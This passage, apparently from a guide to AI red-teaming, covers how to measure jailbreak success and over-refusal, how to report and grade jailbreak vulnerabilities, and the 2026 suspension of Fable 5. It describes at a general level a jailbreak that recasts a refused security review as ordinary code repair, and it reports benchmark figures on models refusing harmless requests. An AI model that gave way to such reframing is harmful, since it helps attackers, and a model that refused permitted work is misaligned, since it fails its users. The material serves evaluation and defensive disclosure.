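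Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because randomness gave more requests a small chance of success. In another experiment, they took 160 prompts from a published study and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times without any jailbreak. 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once, while the best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone presenting a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the request without one.

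An attack success rate is accurate only if the test prompts ask for things the model's policy forbids. The same 160 prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers permitted questions like these gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong. When two models are compared, the judge must also make similar mistakes on both, or its errors will account for part of the measured difference.

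These objections don't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because one reproducible jailbreak is worth reporting even if nobody knows how common it is.

Kaur accepts the criticism but disagrees with people who think it makes safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 independent ones, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of passing them all, so the same result is only weak evidence against rare failures.

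This is a fair defence of benchmarks, but Kaur mostly shows what a test can establish about one model, while Chouldechova and colleagues are concerned with comparing models or attacks. Kaur also agrees that a bound on test prompts implies nothing about real use unless the prompts resemble those in real use. A tester who wants to compare two releases of Wren should therefore send both the same requests, the same number of times and with the same settings, and judge the responses by the same criterion.

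### Measuring over-blocking

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a tester also has to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The harmless requests should be close in subject to the harmful ones, because hardly any model refuses a plainly safe request, such as one for a cake recipe.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and crime. One adversarial prompt is a request for a modernised version of a 1950 Boston robbery, including how the robbers disable the security systems, and its partner is a request only for an account of the robbery. For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about dangerous content. The *risk score* is the average share of these questions to which a panel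 of three language models answers yes. The *over-refusal score* is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clearly the best risk score, but it refused more than one in five harmless prompts. Even so, the harmless prompts are fairly easy. A question about a famous robbery differs in both purpose and style from the harmful prompt it is paired with, so a model could answer it and still refuse a security guard who asks how such robberies work.

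These models are old, and results for current ones are less complete. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts, gives Meta's Muse Spark a risk score of 20.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 20.5, each with a margin of about 3 points. It lists no over-refusal scores for either model, so readers can't tell whether they reached these scores by refusing more requests.

RefusalBench tests newer models and uses more closely matched prompts. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task, but one targets an ordinary human protein, one targets a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one targets a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The overall refusal rates of the 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To see whether models refuse the right prompts, Weidener and colleagues subtract the refusal rate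 for the ordinary proteins from the rate for the most dangerous targets. A model that refuses 90% of the prompts about the most dangerous targets and 10% of those about ordinary proteins scores 0.8, while a model that refuses 95% of both scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

This score treats every refusal in the dangerous set as correct, which is debatable because those prompts describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 prompts that any model should refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused all 75 attempts, while Mistral Large 3 and two other models refused only one, so a low refusal rate for those three is weak evidence of good judgement. Counting refusals also misses partial help, which nine of 18 leading models often gave on the dangerous set.

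Creators' own figures show the same trade-off. According to *Section 8* of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. But it also gave harmful responses to about 2.2% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% for Opus 4.6. In cyber tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For the later Opus 5, Anthropic reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic measured these rates on its own prompts, so they can't be compared with FORTRESS or RefusalBench scores.

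To compare two detectors fairly, a tester can set both to block the same share of harmless requests and then count the harmful ones each catches. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses this method to compare monitors that read a model's internal activations with the model's own refusals. When set to the refusals' false-alarm rate, the monitors were no better at catching harmful prompts.

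### Why a good classifier mostly blocks harmless requests

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. As with the rare signs of psychosis in ChatGPT messages, the share of its blocks that are correct depends on the *base rate*, which is how common harmful requests are.

| Requests | Harmful | Harmful ones blocked | Harmless ones blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
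|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of 1,000, half harmful | 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000, one in 100 harmful | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000,000, one in 10,000 harmful | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last row it blocks about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one. Results from a balanced test set won't show this over-blocking.

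For half the blocks in the last row to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one in 10,000 harmless requests. Showing that the rate is this low takes a large test. By the rule of three, if the classifier blocks none of 500 harmless prompts, the upper bound on its rate of wrongful blocks is still 0.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no blocks.

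The average also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. If a classifier blocked 1% of harmless requests at random, a person who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one block. In practice, a biologist may be blocked every day while someone who asks for recipes never is, so testers should report over-blocking by subject, just as they report successes by request.

### A results table that a reader can check

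Kaur reviewed nine public reports on leading models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the reports included the information a reader would need to account for related prompts. Kaur calls the review preliminary. Developers could publish the missing numbers with almost no effort.

Suppose Tolland runs an automated test of Wren. It would first publish the conditions.

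| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Wren 4.2 through the API, all guardrails on, 7 to 11 December 2026 |
| Forbidden requests | 100 per topic, drawn at random from a list of 2,000 that contains no rewordings of the same request |
| Attempts | 20 per request: four techniques, five times each, with no early stop after a success |
| Success | The response contains a usable dangerous step |
| Judging | Specialists read every response the judge flagged and 300 it cleared, and found no missed successes |
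| Positive control | The same search broke 68 of the 100 explosives requests on an older model |
| Harmless requests | One for each forbidden request, on the same subject and of similar length, sent once |
| Public log | Request number, technique, time and verdict for every attempt, without the prompts |

The results follow, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Topic | Successful attempts | Requests broken at least once | Harmless requests blocked |
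|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 46 of 2,000 | 9 of 100 (4.2% to 16.4%) | 12 of 100 (6.4% to 20.0%) |
| Fraud | 84 of 2,000 | 6 of 100 (2.2% to 12.6%) | 3 of 100 (0.6% to 8.5%) |
| Explosives | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 100 (at most 3.0%) | 30 of 100 (21.2% to 40.0%) |

A reader can recalculate every figure from the log. Fraud has a higher failure rate than malware when counted by attempts and a lower one when counted by requests, but the intervals for requests overlap too much to rank the two. None of the 2,000 attempts on explosives succeeded, but Tolland can't use that count to claim an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, because they were repeated attempts on 100 requests. Nearly a third of the harmless questions about explosives were also blocked.

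The judging entry shows a weakness that isn't visible in the results table. A check of 300 cleared responses found no missed successes, but the judge's miss rate could still be as high as 1%. The judge cleared almost 5,900 responses, so it could have missed nearly 60 successes, and some of them could be about explosives. Before relying on the table's zero for explosives, a reader should ask Tolland to have specialists read more of the cleared explosives responses.

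## Reporting a vulnerability and grading its severity

If the group testing Wren finds a reliable way past its guardrails, Tolland can use the finding to repair the weakness, but anyone who wants ransomware can use it too. The group has to give Tolland enough detail to reproduce the failure without spreading the technique further. Tolland then has to decide how urgently to act.

### From a finding to a report

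The group should first check that the finding repeats. A second person sends the same messages from another account in ten new conversations, and stops each answer as soon as a component on the specialists' list appears. That person also sends the request ten times without the technique, because repetition alone sometimes works. Suppose the technique succeeds seven times and the plain request never does. The 95% interval for the technique's success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. That is far too wide to rank it against other techniques, but the result shows that the failure is real.

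A finding may be real even if it doesn't repeat, because a technique that works 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row. The group can still report it as a single observation and attach the saved conversation, though some creators reject reports they can't reproduce. The specification for Wren requires the leader to inform Tolland on the same day, so the leader should send a short notice at once and the full report after the group finishes repeating the test.

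Tolland's staff need the exact prompts to repeat the failure, but they seldom need all of the dangerous output. The group can send the prompts in full and black out most of the code. The first email should only outline the problem and ask for a secure way to send the prompts and redacted code.

The two sides should also agree when the group may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleve write that researchers in conventional software security used to accept an embargo of a few months. Anthropic sets shorter periods when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of sharing details with defenders after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, unless the company sees a compelling security reason to do otherwise. A tester can cite those periods when negotiating. The agreement should name a calendar date rather than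 "once it is fixed", because a jailbreak may never have a complete fix. If variants still work on that date, the group can publish a general description and withhold the prompts.

Other creators' models may have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to send a separate report to every affected organisation. Tolland's letter gives the group permission to attack only Wren, so the group shouldn't try the technique on rival models to see who is affected. The group can instead describe the technique to those models' creators and let them test it.

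### What a useful report contains

For conventional security flaws, Anthropic asks for the flaw's type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, proof such as screenshots, the possible impact, any suggested fix, and the reporter's plans for publication. It wants one flaw per report. A jailbreak report needs a few more details, since the system may change from week to week and may not respond the same way twice.

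| Item | Entry in the report on Wren |
|---|---|
| Summary | A particular way of rewording a refused request produces a usable part of a ransomware program |
| System | Wren 4.2 on the public chat page, default effort, web search on, memory off |
| Time and accounts | 5 November 2026, 14:10 to 16:40 UTC; two paid accounts opened that week |
| Steps | All messages in order, in an encrypted file |
| Repeats | 7 of 10 new conversations; 0 of 10 without the technique |
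| Output | One component from the specialists' list, with most of the code blacked out |
| Guardrails | No refusal, block or notice of fallback appeared |
| Comparison | The specialists found no free tool that writes the same component from a plain description |
| Reach | Not tested on other requests or other models |
| Who knows | Two testers, the leader and both specialists; a search found no public copy of the technique |
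| Publication | General description on 4 January 2027, without prompts or code |

Grading a jailbreak's reach accurately can conflict with testing it carefully. A jailbreak is more serious if it works on many requests, but trying it on many requests produces more dangerous material, and Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists. It is better to leave this testing to the model's creator, which already has sets of forbidden requests and a secure place to run them. The researcher's report should say that nobody has measured the reach, so that readers don't assume the jailbreak is narrow because the report gives only one example.

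### Where a report can go

| Channel | Who can use it | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button in the product | Any user | A single bad answer | No room to describe the technique |
| Safety mailbox | Anyone | A jailbreak in any subject | May bring only an automated reply |
| Closed bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Paid work on universal jailbreaks for weapons-related subjects | The creator decides whether the tester may ever publish |
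| Anthropic's open cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid, and limited to one subject |
| FLARE-AI | Researchers with a flaw to report | Findings that need an outside coordinator | New, and creators can ignore it |

Google relies on feedback submitted inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or harmful but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Google also has a form for legal complaints but warns that it may not act on them. Both are designed for individual answers, so a tester would have to report a universal jailbreak one answer at a time.

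Reporting by email at least lets a tester describe the problem in full. SpaceXAI excludes model issues from its bounty programme and directs them to a safety address. Anthropic has published two addresses, so a cautious tester might write to both. Its disclosure policy of February 2025 gives one for jailbreaks and other safety issues, and the general bug bounty rules it posted on HackerOne in May 2026 give another.

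In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days and not to take legal action over research that follows the policy. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so a person who emails a jailbreak may want to ask whether either promise applies.

The bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks, since it covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Outside testers can find it hard to tell the two apart, because an ordinary bug in a filter can look just like a jailbreak. The tester can report the model's answer as a jailbreak and mention that a software fault might explain it.

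*Closed bounties* pay for jailbreaks but restrict what the finder can say about them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of one that covers biological threats. People apply, sign a confidentiality agreement, and receive a set of harmful questions and free access to the latest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It grades the answers by an internal rubric at its own discretion. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already resolved.

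OpenAI runs a comparable bounty for biological and other weapons-related subjects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its rule that an agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

Anthropic's open cyber programme, launched after the US government's action against Fable 5, has much looser terms. As of August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone could submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other creators. The programme doesn't pay. It also doesn't cover biological weapons, so a tester who gets Fable 5 to help with one has to use the closed bounty or a mailbox.

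FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that sends vulnerability reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which is outside the AI companies and has handled software flaws since 1988. Researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released the tool in July 2026. CERT/CC contacts the affected companies, helps arrange repairs and embargoes, and publishes advisories afterwards, so no single company can suppress a finding. Whether this will work for jailbreaks depends on AI companies' cooperation, which FLARE-AI can't compel.

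### Do the terms suppress findings?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are concerned that a tester who signs a closed bounty's agreement may never be able to warn the public or a government about a weakness. The terms also don't make clear whether the tester can warn another creator whose model has the same problem. Anthropic promises elsewhere never to restrict such reports, but the biology bounty's rules contain no such exception, so a tester should get a written answer on whether the promise applies before joining. The alternative to signing is often to post the jailbreak online, where attackers can use it until the creator responds.

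They also complain about grading. The creator decides how serious a report is, often by a rubric the tester can't see, and it has an incentive to grade low because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. If the creator rejects a report, the tester isn't paid and still can't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that creators may fear recording known risks because somebody could later use the record against them in court.

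Both authors have an interest in the outcome. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and governments, and Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, finds jailbreaks himself. Their proposals would create more work for organisations like FAR.AI. But Anthropic's pages confirm what they write about its biology bounty, so readers don't have to rely on the two authors for that part of the case.

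The evidence that creators bury findings is weaker. A rule requiring consent doesn't show how often Anthropic refuses it, and the authors give no count of blocked publications. They report that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are. The companies may be biased towards low grades, or FAR.AI may sometimes be wrong. Outsiders can't tell which unless the grades and the reasons for them are published.

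Barton-Cooper writes that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with partly blacked-out evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Readers can't verify this because he hasn't published the technique, and he is right not to, since publishing it would also give it to people who want such weapons. Other testers make their claims in public. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, which remains a claim unless somebody independent reproduces it. A trusted third party could check both kinds of claim without releasing the prompts.

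#### The creators' reasons

Early publication can cause serious harm, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some confidentiality is necessary. The biology bounty also gives participants things an attacker would want, such as the test questions. That is a good reason to keep the questions and the classifier details secret, but a weaker reason to forbid a general description of a jailbreak that no longer works.

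Google objects that repairs need long-term work, and the paper responds that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model's creator can block a class of attacks now and spend years working on the underlying weakness. The long-term work also needs examples, and a reporting channel is an easy way to get them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want creators to keep requiring confidentiality from testers, but with limits. Testers could describe a finding in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes, and could tell governments and other affected creators immediately. Creators would publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A creator could overrule the expert only with a senior manager's approval, and would publish how many times it did so. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and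 Gleave want an independent clearing house that receives reports, grades them and notifies every affected creator at the same time.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A shared scale would make grades easier to dispute, because the tester and the creator would at least be answering the same questions. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, as the kind of agreed standard that jailbreaks lack.

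The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
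| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

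The highest score for capability gain is 4. A score of 0 ends the grading at CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Unreliable output lowers the gain. For example, an attacker who gets ten candidate vulnerabilities, only one of them real, may still need an expert to identify it.

The axes for capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse, but the first concerns expertise in hacking and the second concerns expertise in using language models. Ease of weaponisation counts only the effort that remains once the attacker has the technique. The six hours UK AISI spent developing its jailbreak for GPT-5.5 would therefore affect discoverability, and the time needed to use the finished jailbreak would affect ease.

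*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, as CJS-0.

The summed score sets a minimum level, which the grader can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produced a single output dangerous enough to need a response, nobody can block the jailbreak soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding. The rule prevents a creator from lowering an embarrassing level after calculating it, but the creator can still choose low scores in the first place.

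The severity level is meant to determine the response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to attack a power grid, Anthropic says it will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

#### The same answer at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that the flaw lets attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and that an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

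Suppose that in December 2021 a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell and no other tool could have. The attacker would have gained access to a vast number of systems that nobody knew to protect, so the capability gain would have been large. If the technique found only this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, and the sum might understate the danger. This is a case for raising the level by judgement, because Anthropic counts a new, critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so, even if the technique that found it is narrow.

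Now suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. Its answer is the same, but every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, and a company that never installed the patch is still in danger. The scores differ because CVSS rates the flaw, while CJS rates how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do without it.

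A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a creator can lower it later by grading the jailbreak again. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level by judgement, because the scores have changed.

### Weak points of the scale

#### Who sets the baseline

A capability gain of 0 ends the grading, so a creator that wants a low level only has to show that existing tools can do the same thing. Anthropic made this comparison for the report that led the US government to restrict Fable 5, and found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. On that evidence, the jailbreak would probably be CJS-0. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from the result of its own test, but it may well be right. Others could check by running the same test on the same models if they had the report.

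Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools, so the baseline rises whenever any company releases a better one. A jailbreak can therefore fall from CJS-3 to CJS-1 even if the developer of the jailbroken model fixes nothing. In explaining this axis, Anthropic doesn't say whether a rival model counts if it gives the same help only when jailbroken. If such models count, a technique that works on three companies' models could get a low grade from each company, because the other two companies' models provide the same help.

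*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes that the US government handle jailbreak reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and authorise publication. CNAS also proposes four axes of its own for grading severity.

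| What the grader asks | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work for one question, a conversation or a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

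A severity scale should also record how far a jailbreak extends beyond single questions to multi-step tasks. UK AISI found a Fable 5 jailbreak for single questions within hours but needed days to extend it to multi-step tasks. Government grading has a weakness too. Officials who have already restricted a model over a jailbreak may be reluctant to conclude that it was trivial, just as the model's developer may be reluctant to conclude that it was serious.

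Resilient Cyber would rather give the scale to an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project. Anthropic also has a representative among the founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the creators' influence but not remove it.

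#### Whether the scores should be added

Adding points across axes can be reasonable if each point multiplies harm by the same factor. If every point triples harm, a jailbreak with 2 points on one axis and 1 on another does 3² × 3¹ = 3³, or 27 times the harm of one with no points on either, and the exponent is the sum of the points. This roughly suits the problem, because total harm depends on how much each attacker gains, multiplied by how many tasks the jailbreak covers and how many people can use it. The rule for a capability gain of 0 also fits, since attackers who gain nothing do no extra harm, however many there are.

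A point for discoverability may not multiply harm by as much as a point for capability gain. Anthropic bases the draft on its experience and on feedback from partners and the government, but these can't determine the exact weights. To see why the weights matter, suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt that slightly improves on existing tools | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
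| Secret technique that gives expert-level help | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

A creator that fixed vulnerabilities in order of score would repair the public prompt first. That may be sensible, since people can already use it. But if the secret technique leaked, its score would immediately rise to 13, and the creator would have lost the chance to fix it while it was still secret.

Scoring discoverability also rewards careless disclosure. A jailbreak's discoverability score can fall to 0 if the tester reports it in confidence, but rises to the maximum if the tester posts it online. If creators respond faster to higher severity levels, or later tie payments to them, careful testers will get slower responses or less money than careless ones. Creators could avoid this by basing deadlines and rewards on the level the jailbreak would have if it became public. The Wren group can help by giving its four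 judgements separately, with a reason for each, as well as the total.

Experience with CVSS is another reason not to rely on a total. Resilient Cyber points out that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal bodies, partly because a flaw's score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Differences between systems matter less on a creator's own chat page, where users have broadly similar tools, than in products built on the model. But whether anyone is already using the jailbreak matters just as much on the chat page, and usually only the creator has the logs to find out.

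#### Harms other than hacking

The scale would be harder to use for biology. A security specialist can run an exploit on a test machine and compare it with what a scanner finds. Nobody should grow a pathogen to test a model's instructions, so experts would have to judge the capability gain. There is also less reason to tolerate a model providing help that other tools already offer. Once scanners can detect a software flaw, defenders can use them to find and patch it, but making instructions for a pathogen public doesn't protect people against it.

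For some harms, capability gain is the wrong measure of severity. Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to tell a suicidal person how many painkillers would be fatal. If the number is already in medical reference books, the logic of the CJS scale would put the jailbreak at level 0, although the answer could help kill someone. Anthropic designed the scale only for cyber jailbreaks, so this isn't an error in the draft, but it is a reason not to reuse the same axes for every subject.

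The bounty operator 0DIN uses a scale covering several subjects, including illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyright. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* describes software that scores each response from 0 to 100 for how much forbidden content it contains. 0DIN combines this score with measures of how widely the technique applies and how easily an attacker can adapt it to a new subject into a final score from 0 to 10. The content score doesn't depend on what other tools can do, so it needs no baseline and wouldn't fall just because scanners had improved. But it measures how complete an answer is, so a complete chapter of a Harry Potter novel could score as high as complete instructions for a nerve agent. Anyone comparing the two would have to judge separately how much harm each could do.

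## Repairing a guardrail and testing it again

After Tolland confirms the report on Wren, it has to decide what to change. It could rewrite Wren's instructions in an afternoon, but that may not help much. Taking Wren offline would stop the attack, but it would also stop people from using Wren for anything else.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Speed | Breadth | Side effects | How easily the creator can undo it |
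|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | Interfaces that use the system prompt | May change unrelated answers | Very easily |
| New or retrained classifier | Days to weeks | Requests that pass through the classifier, in the subjects it covers | Blocks more harmless requests | Easily, by restoring the old version or moving the threshold |
| Further safety training | Weeks to months | Every interface that uses the new model | May change behaviour that nobody meant to change | By restoring the old model and losing the new one's other improvements |
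| Restricted access | Hours to days | Anything that people without access might ask | Shuts out honest users and relies on vetting | Easily |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Everything | Nobody can use the model | Easily in technical terms, but others may have to agree |

The speeds are rough estimates based on a few cases. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the day it recognised the model's sycophancy. Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite and retrain Fable 5's biology classifier, and released the new version two months after the model.

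Instructions can also give a model facts that its training data doesn't include. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Claude's system prompt about Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, which came after the model's training cutoff.

Tolland can combine repairs. It might change the instructions on the day of the report, add a classifier two weeks later, and include examples of the attack in the next model's safety training.

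### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested it that week and found a way past its cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

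On Friday 12 June the US Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic received his letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and, because it couldn't check its users' nationality, switched off both models for everyone. A log in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, independently confirms when Fable 5 went offline. His script was sending the model a greeting about once a minute. It got a reply just before 9:58 pm but none a minute later, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

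Talks in Washington stalled the following Tuesday. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government was relying on control over who could use it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) confirms that users could select Fable 5 again on 1 July.

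These dates are not in dispute, but the two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the latest model. The press accounts don't settle which is right.

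It is also unclear how fully Lutnick explained his order. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter, says he gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, says he cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Both accounts can be true if he named this risk without explaining how Amazon's finding increased it. Anthropic also said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

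### The dispute over severity

Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary code repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

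Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a technique that found a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the kind of output Moussouris calls a test script, because one way to test a security repair is to attack the flaw and check that the attack fails. Both defenders and attackers could use such a script.

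Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals also argued that other models could do this kind of work. Moussouris, who signed the letter, says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter supports Anthropic's general point but doesn't confirm its test.

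The government's side comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that they didn't consider other models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the flaws in Amazon's report matter less than the capability behind the guardrail, since even a small gap could let someone get help that no other model can give. Anthropic's comparison only partly answers this concern, because it shows that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did for Amazon, but not that they could match what it might have done for someone who pushed the technique further. Still, the officials quoted by Axios gave no example of the technique producing anything that other models couldn't, and on the published evidence the finding was minor.

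A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Nobody can check that claim, but a creator can tighten a filter for a few days while it disputes how severe a problem is, and loosen the filter again if the creator turns out to be right.

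### What Anthropic's repair achieved

Anthropic trained an improved classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

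The end of the export controls is weak evidence that the classifier works. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he referred to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that he publicly described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is not a technical standard a tester could apply.

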